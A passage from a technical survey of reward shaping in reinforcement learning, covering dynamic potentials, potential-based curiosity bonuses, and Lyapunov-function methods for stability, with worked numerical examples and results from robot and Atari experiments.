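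A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by basing it on the agent's own value estimates. Earlier proofs did not cover this, because they assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed the assumption by attaching a time to each potential:

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s)

When the potential changes over time, the agent gains the potential that s′ has on arrival and loses the same amount on the next step. The terms still cancel, leaving only the potential of the state where the agent begins. This is the same for every action, so the agent doesn't need to add anything back when choosing one. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one has no equivalent set of starting value estimates.

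The guarantee depends on when the program evaluates a changing potential. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a state's potential drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as the agent enters, because the state is no longer new. If the program uses the old potential for the arrival reward and the new one for the departure penalty, the agent gains 0.9 and then loses 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.45. Devlin and Kudenko's pairing uses the new potential for both, so the arrival reward is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which the discounted departure penalty cancels exactly.

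Many algorithms break the pairing by storing past moves and learning from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns against keeping the stored potential of the state that the agent left while recomputing the potential of the state it reached. In the earlier task, with potentials of 0.5 for S and 0 for B, a round trip from S earns −0.095 in shaping reward after discounting. If the program later raises the potentials to 1.5 and 1, a round trip earns −0.285. But if it uses the old potential for the state left and the new one for the state reached, the move from S to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the move back earns 0.9 × 1.5 − 0 = 1.35. A round trip then earns about 1.6, so the agent can gain reward by moving back and forth between the two states.

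The program can avoid this by recomputing both potentials with the current version. Each version then defines a properly shaped task with the original optimal policies. But the rewards change with every update, and the theorem does not establish that a learner will keep up with them.

The guarantee also depends on the inputs to the potential. If the only input is time, one can add time to the state and apply the theorem to the enlarged task. The same works for a summary of the agent's history, such as visit counts, if the next summary depends only on the current one and the agent's latest move. A potential built from the agent's own value estimates would require adding the whole learning program to the state. Bahrpeyma argues that a guarantee for such an enlarged process does not carry over to the original task.

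A weaker guarantee holds for potentials that depend on the agent's entire history, according to Bahrpeyma's account of work by Lidayan and colleagues (2025). If such a potential is bounded and only ever rises during training, the agent's return eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best possible. One such potential is the share of a maze that the agent has explored. It can't rise above 1, so the gains from exploring eventually become too small to matter.

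### Making curiosity bonuses safe

Designers often reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which is called intrinsic motivation. A popular method, random network distillation (RND), trains a neural network to predict the output of a second network with random weights, and gives the agent a bonus when the prediction is poor. The bonus for a state shrinks as the agent returns to it, so it depends on the whole training history as well as the current move.

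Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching states it can't predict, can easily change the optimal policy. In one experiment, researchers put a screen flashing random images into a maze, and an agent with this kind of bonus got stuck in front of it because it could never predict the next image.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simple conversion called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the attempt, when the program subtracts a penalty that cancels them all. Because later rewards count for less, the penalty has to be larger than the sum of the bonuses. Suppose an attempt has three steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent earns bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two. The penalty on the last step must then be 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.79. Discounted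 to the first step, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 and the penalty is worth 0.81 × 1.79, also about 1.45, so they cancel.

The conversion works only if attempts end and bonuses do not depend on later actions. At any point in an attempt, part of the penalty cancels the bonuses still to come. The rest takes back past bonuses, which the agent can no longer change. If a later action could change the size of a past bonus, the agent would have a reason to act differently. RND meets this condition, but most forms of "empowerment", which reward an agent for keeping its options open, do not, because their bonuses depend on future actions.

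Since curiosity bonuses are usually positive, PBIM gives small rewards throughout an attempt and imposes a large penalty at the end. For a while, the agent may assign a low value to finishing, even if finishing means reaching the goal. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus at each step, so the expected bonus and expected penalty are both zero.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general version of the idea, called generalized reward matching (GRM). The designer chooses when the program takes back each bonus, possibly in parts. The program must take back every bonus in full by the end of the attempt, and must never take one back before giving it. In the tested versions, it takes each bonus back after a fixed delay, or at the end of the attempt if that comes sooner. With a delay of zero, the agent gets no bonus,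 and with a very long delay, the method is the same as PBIM.

They tested the methods in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earned a bonus each time it visited a cell, and the bonus shrank with repeated visits to that cell during the same attempt. This gave the agent a reason to delay reaching the goal. The following results are for the largest bonus they tried, with γ = 0.995 and 10 million steps of training.

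| Bonus | Average steps per attempt at the end | Training steps until convergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 634.8 | did not converge |
| Unconverted | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM, normalised | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| PBIM, not normalised | 634.7 | did not converge |
| GRM, delay of 10, normalised | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, delay of 1, normalised | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
| GRM, delay of 1, not normalised | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

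The unconverted bonus helped the agent find the goal but left it with a slow route. Most of the conversions produced faster routes with less training. Every conversion in the table has the same theoretical guarantee, yet the results range from about 36 steps to complete failure. Normalised PBIM converged quickly, but its route took about 15 more steps than the best method's. In an easier setting, with γ = 0.99 and a smaller bonus, the agent learned the task without any bonus and averaged 35.9 steps in the end.

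Forbes and colleagues also tested whether a useless bonus would do harm. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, an agent without a bonus learned the best route, 13 steps long, in around 500 attempts. With the unconverted RND bonus, it needed around 4,000 attempts to reach similar rewards and still settled on a worse route. With the normalised conversions, it learned the best route about as fast as it did without a bonus.

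### The failure in Montezuma's Revenge

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went beyond those small tasks and tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rewards so rare that agents without a curiosity bonus seldom find any. Attempts can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99. To take back a bonus from the first step at the end of such an attempt, PBIM has to subtract about 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁹, times the original amount. In DoorKey, with at most 640 steps and the same discount factor, the multiplier was about 600 at most. The penalties in Montezuma's Revenge drove the agent to choose one action, standing still, with near certainty, and it never scored a point.

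GRM avoids such inflation if the delay is short. The best delay was one step, but even then the agent scored significantly lower than with the unconverted RND bonus (p = 0.009 with normalisation and 0.031 without). An adapted version of PIES faded out the bonus over the first half of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. A fixed schedule can remove the bonus while the agent still needs it to find rewards.

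Forbes and colleagues therefore looked for a looser condition. A bonus preserves the set of optimal policies if it leaves all the best actions tied for best and all the others worse, even when it adds different amounts to different actions. Their method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately, and changes a bonus only when it would change this ranking. For example, suppose the current policy is worth 1 in task reward, an action is worth 0.8, and no further bonuses are expected. A bonus of 0.1 brings the action to 0.9, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. A bonus of 0.5 would bring the action to 1.3, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.2. When an action is at least as good as the current policy in task reward, ADOPS raises its bonus if the action would otherwise look worse.

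ADOPS works in tasks that never end and allows bonuses that depend on future actions. It also allows rewards that no potential function can produce. For example, an extra reward equal to the task reward doubles every return without changing which policy is optimal. ADOPS in its ideal form would keep this reward unchanged, while GRM would remove the part that depends on the agent's actions.

In exchange, the guarantee depends on the learner. The proof requires that training settle only on "stable" policies, ones where changing the action in any single state would not produce a clearly preferable policy. It also assumes the true values of actions are known, but a real program has only estimates, which are poor early in training. The 1999 theorem needs neither assumption.

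In Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES, GRM and PBIM. The best version phased in the correction, so the agent began with the unconverted bonus and had the full correction only at the end. Forbes and colleagues reported a significant advantage over RND alone only for this version (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). Since they tried three versions, this is modest evidence of an improvement over the unconverted bonus. A version that began with half the usual bonus learned fastest, so the size of the bonus also affected the results.

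## What a Lyapunov function guarantees: stability, which is not optimality

Control engineers often want a machine to reach a target and stay there, as when a robot arm holds a position, and will accept any controller that reliably does this. To prove that a controller does, they use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system approaches the target. This makes it look like a potential with the sign reversed. Several groups have used Lyapunov functions to guide learning agents, but these functions guarantee stability rather than policy invariance.

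### What it means for a system to be stable

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. It is stable if the system stays within any chosen distance of it, however small, provided that the system starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it, and exponentially stable if the distance shrinks at least as fast as Ce^(−αt) for some positive constants C and α. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, illustrates the differences with a pendulum. Without friction, a hanging pendulum is stable but not asymptotically stable, because it swings forever after a small push. Friction makes it asymptotically stable.

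Convergence does not guarantee stability. A motor can bring a pendulum upright from almost any start by pumping in energy until the pendulum has just enough to reach the top. But with this control alone, a slight disturbance at the top can send the pendulum all the way round before it comes back, so the upright position is not stable.

Even for a pendulum, the equations of motion are hard to solve. Tedrake avoids solving them by looking at the energy E, which friction changes at the rate

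dE/dt = −bθ̇²

where b is the strength of the friction and θ̇ is the speed of rotation. The energy never rises. It stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, but the pendulum can't stay there, so it starts moving and loses energy again. It must therefore end up at an equilibrium.

A Lyapunov function V serves the same purpose as energy in systems that have no natural energy. It has to be zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every path the system can take. For example, if a system's one variable x changes at the rate −x + x³, then V = x²/2 changes at the rate −x² + x⁴. At x = 0.5, V is 0.125 and falls at a rate of about 0.19. The rate is negative everywhere between −1 and 1 except at zero, so the system converges to zero from any start in that range. V gives no guarantee outside that range. At x = 1.2 it rises, and in this system x diverges to infinity from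 any start beyond ±1.

That system has no controls. When an agent can act, V is a control Lyapunov function if every state has an available action that decreases V.

### Why a one-step decrease settles a long-run question

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) gives a short proof for systems that move in steps. Suppose L is positive outside a goal region, and every step either enters the region or lowers L by at least 0.5. If L starts at 10, the system must reach the region within 20 steps, because otherwise L would fall to zero or below outside the region, where it must be positive. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, or on predicting more than one step ahead.

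L can decrease at every step without the system ever reaching its goal. If L starts at 2 and falls by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, it never drops below 1. If L falls by at least a fixed amount each step, the system reaches the goal within a limited number of steps. If L falls by a fixed fraction each step, it converges exponentially. At 10% per step, about half a percent of the starting value remains after 50 steps. In a random system, it is often unrealistic to guarantee a decrease at every step. If L has an upper limit, it is enough for each step to have at least a fixed chance of lowering L by at least a fixed amount. The system then reaches the goal with probability 1, but there is no limit on how many steps it may take.

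Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies even if the potential is completely wrong for the task. But a Lyapunov function has to fit the system's actual dynamics, so the designer usually needs a model of them.

### Many stable policies and one cheapest

Suppose a machine is a distance x from its target and corrects a fraction k of this error on each step. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. Let the cost of each step be x² for the error plus u² for the effort, without discounting, where u = −kx is the correction. The function V = x² decreases for every k between 0 and 2, which proves that all of these policies are stable. Starting from x = 1, their total costs are as follows.

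| Fraction corrected per step | V after one step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.618 | 0.15 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.33 |

The optimal policy corrects about 62% of the error. The Lyapunov certificate is not enough to identify this policy. Choosing the action that lowers V fastest doesn't find it either, because that action corrects the whole error at once, at a cost of 2.

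Tedrake explains the gap by comparing V with the optimal cost-to-go, the lowest total cost still to come from each state. Under the optimal policy, the cost-to-go must fall at exactly the rate the system incurs costs. In the example, it is 1.618x² and falls by 1.38 on the first step, which is that step's cost. A Lyapunov function has to fall but can do so at any rate, so it is much easier to find.

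Conversely, an optimal policy need not be stable. Suppose the error doubles on each step unless the agent corrects it, so the next error is 2x + u, and the cost is again x² + u². With a discount factor of 0.3, the optimal policy is u = −0.92x, which lets the error grow by 8% per step forever. Its total discounted cost from x = 1 is 2.84, while a policy that shrinks the error by 10% per step costs 2.92. Future errors are discounted so heavily that preventing them isn't worth the effort. In this system, the optimal policy is stable only if the discount factor exceeds 1/3.

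### Restricting the agent to actions that decrease the function

Lyapunov shaping adds the change in a Lyapunov function to an existing cost function. Perkins and Barto instead leave the reward alone and allow only actions that decrease the Lyapunov function. Their guarantee therefore holds from the first attempt, whether the agent is following a good policy, exploring at random or learning badly.

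They tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it straight up, so the agent has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. The Lyapunov function is the energy the pendulum still needs. Each second, the agent chose between two controllers that push in the direction of motion, one with more force than the other. Both add at least a minimum amount of energy per second, so every sequence of choices succeeds. Once the pendulum had the energy it needed, the program switched off the motor and let it coast to the top, so it could never swing dangerously fast.

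Perkins and Barto compared this agent with three others that had progressively less built-in knowledge. One could also apply a constant push to the left or right, and another could apply only these pushes. The last had the pushes and a balancing controller, but the program did not switch off its motor as it did for the other agents. Each agent had 25 training runs of 20,000 attempts, and the results below come from test attempts without exploration.

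| Available actions | Success in first 10 tests | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Energy-raising and constant pushes | 96% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant pushes only | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant pushes and balancing, no automatic coasting | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The restricted agent was by far the best at the start but the slowest at the end. The motor adds energy at a rate equal to its force times the speed of rotation, so it adds almost none while the pendulum is slowing down to change direction. Pushing against the motion is faster overall, because it turns the pendulum round quickly and gets it back to high speeds. But this briefly lowers the energy, which the restricted agent is not allowed to do. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that the restriction can exclude better policies, but consider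 this acceptable in return for the guarantee when a suitable function is available.

### Building the reward from the function

A second approach lets the agent take any action and bases the reward on the Lyapunov function. Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *CLF-RL* to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk. They first computed a reference gait, which gives the desired position and speed of the body parts at each moment. The Lyapunov function V is a weighted sum of the squares of the robot's deviations from this gait.

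A typical tracking reward depends only on the size of the deviation, so a robot returning to the gait gets the same reward as one drifting away, if both are equally far off. Li and colleagues rewarded a low V and added a penalty whenever V fell more slowly than a chosen rate. Their reward also had terms for keeping the standing foot still and limiting effort.

Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory for this design. In its simplest form, the cost of taking action u in state x and arriving in x′ is

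ℓ(x, u) = βV(x) + ρ[V(x′) − V(x) + λV(x)]₊

The subscript + means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero, β and ρ are positive weights, and λ is the fraction by which V should fall on each step. For example, if V is 1 and λ is 0.19, the next V should be at most 0.81. If the next V is 0.9, the agent receives a penalty of β for the present error and 0.09ρ for the slow decrease.

The theorem is that the policy with the lowest discounted total of this cost makes the target exponentially stable. It assumes that

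- V lies between c₁ and c₂ times the squared distance from the target, for positive constants c₁ and c₂;
- some controller lowers V by at least the fraction λ on every step;
- the optimal cost-to-go J is finite and continuous, and some policy attains it.

For starts close enough to the target, the distance after k steps is then at most

√(c₂ / (c₁(1 − γ(1 − λ)))) × (1 − λ)^(k/2)

times the initial distance. With V = x², γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.19, this is 1.92 × 0.9ᵏ, so after 20 steps less than a quarter of the initial distance remains.

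The proof compares the optimal policy with the controller that the second assumption provides. That controller never incurs the penalty, and under it V shrinks to at most 0.81 of its previous value on each step. With β = 1, its total discounted cost is therefore at most V/(1 − 0.9 × 0.81), or V/0.271. The optimal policy's cost-to-go, J, can be no higher. The current step costs at least V, which is at least 27.1% of J, so the discounted future cost is at most 72.9% of J. Dividing by 0.9 to undo the discount shows that the cost-to-go at the next step is at most 81% of J. J therefore falls by at least 19% on every step, which makes it a Lyapunov function too.

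This argument works for every discount factor below 1 because the simplest cost has no term for effort. With the ordinary cost in the earlier example, which has one, a low discount factor made divergence optimal. Robot training penalises effort and uses rewards that level off when V is large. For this version, Olkin and colleagues prove exponential stability under two more conditions. The stabilising controller's effort cost must be at most a constant times V, and the discount factor must be high enough relative to the other constants.

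The theorem covers the optimal policy for the reward built from V, but not the network that training returns. It does not relate that policy to a separate task reward. CLF-RL replaces the task reward instead of adding to it, so the theorem does not address policy invariance.

A corollary comes closer to describing the trained agent. If a learned controller's actions always stay within a fixed distance of the optimal ones, and the resulting motion is smooth enough, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on that distance. But the training procedure does not guarantee such a bound. Olkin and colleagues list other gaps: training uses random actions while the deployed robot uses their average, and the theory does not account for the limits of the network or the sudden changes in motion when a foot hits the ground. The theorem also concerns convergence to a single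 point, whereas walking requires convergence to a repeating cycle.

Li and colleagues also construct V as if the motors could directly set the acceleration of each tracked quantity, which avoids calculations with the full robot model. On a real humanoid, some of these accelerations depend on the feet pushing against the ground. The construction therefore leaves open whether the robot always has an action that lowers V fast enough, as the theorem requires.

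Most of the evidence for the trained controllers comes from experiments. Olkin and colleagues trained a network to push a point towards a target in a simple simulation. When they checked it from 2,000 starting states, it stayed within the theoretical bound. A G1 trained with the same kind of reward moved from standing into a steady walk.

Li and colleagues also compared their walking controller with one trained on a conventional hand-tuned reward. Carrying 3.55 kg in a backpack, the robot walked about as well as before with their controller, but drifted off course and hit a table with the conventional one. Their robot also walked a quarter of a mile outdoors without falling. In simulation, leaving out the penalty for slow decrease made speed tracking somewhat less accurate, but the robot still walked reasonably well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reference gait and the tracking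 reward.

*Chasing Stability* (Olkin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a G1 running on a treadmill at about 2.2 metres per second recovered from balls thrown at it and planks sent under its feet. *Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, 2026) reports running at up to 3.3 metres per second. It also tests how well simulated robots obeyed speed commands, and these tests show how the built reward can differ from the task. The designers wanted the robot to run at the commanded speed, but the Lyapunov reward measures closeness to a reference gait. The table gives the average error in forward speed, in metres per second, over 50 trials at each speed. All three rewards used the same set of reference gaits, and the reward in the last column replaces the Lyapunov terms with a standard reward for imitating the reference.

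| Commanded speed | Lyapunov reward | Lyapunov and speed rewards | Imitation and speed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.251 | 0.157 | 0.293 |
| 2.0 | 0.096 | 0.129 | 0.240 |
| 2.6 | 0.316 | 0.107 | 0.177 |
| 3.2 | 0.674 | 0.083 | 0.070 |

With the Lyapunov reward alone, the error at 3.2 metres per second was more than a fifth of the commanded speed. Adding a separate reward for speed removed most of that error, but made the error at 2.0 metres per second slightly larger. With the speed reward included, the Lyapunov terms did better than imitation at the three lower speeds and about equally well at the highest.

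### Making the optimum meet a deadline

Exponential stability limits how slowly a system converges, but an engineer may need the system to arrive by a particular time. De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023), in *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, design rewards for this purpose without a Lyapunov function or a model of the system. The engineer chooses a goal region whose size is the tolerable long-run error, then sets a deadline for entering it (the settling time) and a time until which the system must stay inside. The method adds a bonus for every step that ends inside the region and a penalty for leaving.

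Suppose there is no other reward, γ is 0.9, the deadline is step 10 and the bonus is 2.8. A system that enters at step 10 and stays forever earns 2.8 × 0.9⁹/(1 − 0.9), or about 10.8. One that enters at step 11 earns at most 9.8, so a return above 10 proves that the system met the deadline. For such a return to prove that the system also stayed until after step 20, the penalty for leaving must be at least 131, because the bonuses can add up to almost 28 and discounting reduces a penalty at step 20 to about 14% of its size.

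With these numbers, every path that earns more than 10 meets all the requirements. If any policy earns more than 10 from the given starting state, the optimal policy does too, so it meets the requirements. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, and it doesn't show that any policy earns more than 10. Some paths that meet the requirements earn less than 10. For example, a system that enters at step 10 and leaves at step 21 has met them, but the penalty for leaving outweighs its bonuses.

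An engineer can also check a trained agent by running the learned policy without exploration and comparing its return with the threshold. This works whether or not training has found the optimum. De Lellis and colleagues trained agents on a pendulum and a simulated lunar lander, with five training runs per task, and all of the learned policies met the requirements.

These bonuses and penalties do not come from a potential, and they can change the optimal policy of the original reward. If that reward favoured arriving late to save effort, the new one can make punctual arrival optimal. The bonuses and penalties can also be very large. For the pendulum, with γ = 0.99, a deadline of 500 steps and a required stay until after step 1,000, the bonus was about 15,000 and the penalty about 35 billion. Average returns fell during training even as the agent improved, because it reached the goal region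 more often and was then knocked out by random exploratory actions. De Lellis and colleagues warn that such large but infrequent rewards can make the overall signal sparse, which may slow learning, especially with neural networks.

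## Lyapunov shaping and when it keeps the original optimum

In CLF-RL, a reward built from a Lyapunov function takes the place of the task reward. Lyapunov shaping instead keeps the task's own cost and adds the change in a Lyapunov function. When the system moves from state x to state x′, the agent pays the task cost plus

W(x′) − W(x)

where W is a candidate Lyapunov function, one that the designer hopes some action can always decrease. Potential-based shaping does nearly the same. A cost is a negative reward, so the potential is −W and the added cost is γW(x′) − W(x). The two formulas differ only by the factor γ, but because of this difference Lyapunov shaping can change which policy is optimal.

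### What the missing discount factor adds

The added cost splits into two parts:

W(x′) − W(x) = [γW(x′) − W(x)] + (1 − γ)W(x′)

The part in square brackets is the potential-based term. Along a trajectory it cancels down to −W(x₀), which no action can change. The other part does not cancel. As Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, show in an appendix, the discounted total of the added costs is

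−W(x₀) + (1 − γ)[W(x₁) + γW(x₂) + γ²W(x₃) + …]

W is positive everywhere except at the target, so the agent receives a penalty for each step that ends away from the target. The penalty is 1% of W when γ = 0.99 and half of W when γ = 0.5. When γ = 1, the penalty disappears and the added costs sum to the final value of W minus the first. If every trajectory worth considering ends at the target, this sum is the same for all of them, so the optimal policies do not change.

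Suppose a system starts at W = 5 and can reach a goal with W = 0 by two routes. Route A has a task cost of 3 and passes through a state with W = 1. Route B has a task cost of 2 and passes through a state with W = 6. Each route takes two steps, and the agent incurs the whole task cost on the first, so route B is better by 1 at any discount factor.

With γ = 0.5 and Lyapunov shaping, the first step of route A costs 3 + (1 − 5) = −1. The second step costs 0 − 1 = −1, or −0.5 after discounting, for a total of −1.5. The first step of route B costs 2 + (6 − 5) = 3. The second step costs −6, or −3 after discounting, for a total of 0. The agent therefore takes route A. Most of the credit for route B arrives on the second step, when W falls from 6 to 0, and discounting halves that credit.

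| Discount factor | Lyapunov shaping, route A | Lyapunov shaping, route B | Potential-based, route A | Potential-based, route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.9 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | 3 | −2 | −3 |

The discounted form keeps route B ahead by 1 at every γ. With Lyapunov shaping, the penalty is (1 − γ) × 1 on route A and (1 − γ) × 6 on route B. The difference, 5(1 − γ), exceeds route B's advantage of 1 whenever γ is below 0.8. Above 0.8, route B remains optimal, but only because its advantage in task cost is larger than the difference in penalties. A designer would need to know the task costs and the values of W along each route to predict this.

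In the earlier example, leaving γ out of a potential made the agent wait forever beside a goal of lower potential. A Lyapunov function W is lowest at the target, so the same omission makes the agent put too much weight on lowering W, even when a detour through higher values would give a higher return.

### Why a short-sighted agent can manage

Whether this change does harm depends on why the designer chose the discount factor γ. In some tasks, later costs matter less. But control engineers usually care about the long run and may lower γ only because agents then need less data. "The original optimum" can therefore mean either the best policy at the γ used in training or the best policy without discounting, and these can be very different.

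The difference appears in the system from the previous section whose error doubles unless the agent corrects it (next error 2x + u, cost x² + u²). For each cost, the table gives the next error as a multiple of the present one under the optimal policy. If the multiple is above 1, the error grows forever.

| Discount factor | Task cost alone | With W = x² | With W = 5x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
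| 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

At γ = 1 all three costs have the same optimal policy. At γ = 0.3 the optimal policy under the task cost alone diverges, while the optimal policies under both shaped costs converge. Shaping therefore changes the optimum at γ = 0.3 and brings it closer to the undiscounted one. Potential-based shaping would keep the task cost's optimal policies (first column) for any W, so at γ = 0.3 it would preserve the diverging policy.

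In the extreme case γ = 0, the agent considers only the cost of its next step. The potential-based term is then −W(x), which is the same for every action and so can't guide the choice. The Lyapunov term is still W(x′) − W(x), which favours actions that lower W. All of this guidance comes from the term (1 − γ)W(x′), which is also the part that changes the objective.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains Westenbroek and colleagues' use of a zero discount factor differently. It treats this as a benefit of potential-based shaping, because a well-chosen potential lets an agent be much more short-sighted. That is right only if the shaping formula keeps a higher discount factor than the agent uses, and this mismatch breaks the guarantee of policy invariance.

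The best W is the lowest undiscounted cost still to come from each state, which is the counterpart of the ideal potential. With it, even an agent with γ = 0 acts optimally for the long run. In the example, this W is about 4.24x², and every entry in its column would be 0.38. Designers rarely know this function, but a rougher W can still help. The agent may then need a higher discount factor.

### Conditions for stability

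Westenbroek and colleagues prove how good W has to be for systems in which actions have predictable results. Let Q(x) be the part of the task cost that depends on the state, such as x² in the example. Let C be a number such that the lowest total cost from any state x is at most C × Q(x). A policy whose total cost exceeds the optimum by at most δ × Q(x) stabilises the system if

C + δ < 1/(1 − γ)

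The same condition applies to the task cost and to the shaped cost, each with its own C and δ. The task cost is never negative, so its C is at least 1, but the shaped cost can be negative, which allows a much smaller C.

In the example, this condition guarantees that the optimal policy is stable for discount factors above 0.75 with the task cost alone and above about 0.67 with W = x². With W = 5x², it guarantees stability at every discount factor below 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the true thresholds are lower, at 1/3 with the task cost alone (as in the previous section) and zero with W = x².

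A low C also extends the stability guarantee to policies further from the optimum. At γ = 0.9, under the task cost alone, a policy can exceed the optimal cost by up to 5.8x² and still be guaranteed to stabilise the system. With W = 5x², the margin is 10.8x², measured in the shaped cost. Training therefore doesn't have to reach the optimum, but someone still has to show that a particular trained policy falls within the margin.

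C is zero or less if, from every state, some action lowers W by at least the task cost of that step. With W = 5x², for example, an agent at x = 1 can choose u = −1.67, which has a task cost of 3.78 and lowers W by 4.44. W = x² doesn't meet this condition because no action lowers it by as much as the task cost.

When W is a poor guess, the agent can partly correct it. The proof uses W + γṼ as its Lyapunov function, where Ṽ is the total shaped cost of the agent's policy. In the example with W = x² and γ = 0.3, this sum is 1.77x² under the optimal policy, and it rises to 4.24x², the undiscounted optimum, at γ = 1. A higher discount factor therefore allows a larger correction but makes the learning problem harder. Westenbroek and colleagues also define a weaker condition for functions that the agent can lower only over several steps, but they leave estimating the discount factor such a function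 requires to future work.

### Results on robots

Westenbroek and colleagues compared shaped costs with standard ones on several simulated machines, tuning the discount factor separately for each cost. The table shows how much training it took with each cost to reach similar performance or, for the pendulum, to find a controller that stabilised it.

| Simulated task | With Lyapunov shaping | With a standard cost |
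|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, following a set speed | about 2,000 steps | about 24,000 steps |
| Four-legged robot, carrying an unknown load | about 22,000 steps | about 48,000 steps |
| Two-legged robot with doubled mass | 40,000 steps | not reached after 1.2 million steps |
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 5 rounds of training | 92 rounds |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 198 rounds | 389 rounds |

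The shaped agent needed less training in every case, but the reduction varied. On the pendulum, it depended on the motor's strength, because the candidate W was designed for a motor strong enough to push the pendulum straight up. With a weak motor, the agent often could not lower W on the next step, so it needed a higher discount factor, and the reduction fell from about 95% to about half. For the four-legged robot with the load, the best discount factor was 0.99 under both cost functions, and the reduction was also about half.

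The two-legged robot started with a controller designed for its normal weight, so it fell within a few steps once its mass had doubled. After 40,000 time steps, or 40 seconds of simulated walking, the shaped agent followed the intended gait closely. The agent with the standard cost could keep walking after 620,000 time steps but followed the gait less well.

Westenbroek and colleagues also trained real machines with γ = 0. A Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, followed speed commands much more accurately after five minutes of walking. When it carried a load of about a third of its weight, one minute of data cut its tracking error to about a third of what it had been. The A1's reward contained only the change in W and a term for effort. The tracking goal entered only through W, so there was no separate tracking cost whose optimum the shaping could preserve.

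For a pole attached to a moving cart, they trained a controller in simulation with γ = 0.999 and used its estimate of future cost as W, rather than designing W by hand. At such a high discount factor, this estimate should be close to the undiscounted cost-to-go, the ideal choice of W. The simulated controller failed on the real machine, but with a small correction trained at γ = 0, it swung the pole up after one 10-second attempt. After a second attempt, it did so reliably and recovered from pushes.

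In a simulated version of this experiment, the experimenters tripled the cart's weight and friction and raised the pole's mass, inertia and length by a quarter. One agent continued training on the original reward and another used the shaped reward with γ = 0. Over 10 training runs each, the shaped agents learned to swing up the pole sooner and scored higher on the original reward, even though they were no longer maximising it. The method failed when the experimenters instead halved the pole's length and mass, possibly because the old cost estimate no longer suited the new dynamics.

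The shaped agent has two advantages in these comparisons. It can use a lower discount factor, and W gives it information about the dynamics that the other agent lacks. A third agent using the potential-based form of the same W would help to separate their effects, but none of the comparisons includes one.

Numerical methods can compute a suitable W for systems with up to about five dimensions. For larger systems, López and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Decomposing Control Lyapunov Functions for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, split the system into overlapping parts, compute a function for each and add the functions together. The sum is a control Lyapunov function if some action can lower all of the functions at once, which they have to assume when the parts share the same controls.

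They then used the same undiscounted term as Westenbroek and colleagues. A simulated car took under 12,000 steps to learn to reach a target with γ = 0.9, compared with about 30,000 with a standard cost and γ = 0.99. On a simulated lunar lander, shaping allowed a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.98 and cut training from about 3,000 attempts to about 700 with one algorithm and 900 with another. A real drone learned to land with less than half the data. The car and lander simulations used only four or five training runs per method, but the results support the idea that a good W can reduce how far ahead the agent needs to look.

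### Long-run average cost

Some systems, such as a server that processes jobs, never finish their task. The server's operator wants the average queue to be as short as possible over the long run, so the natural objective is the average cost per step, without discounting. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, presented what they describe as the first shaping framework for this kind of objective.

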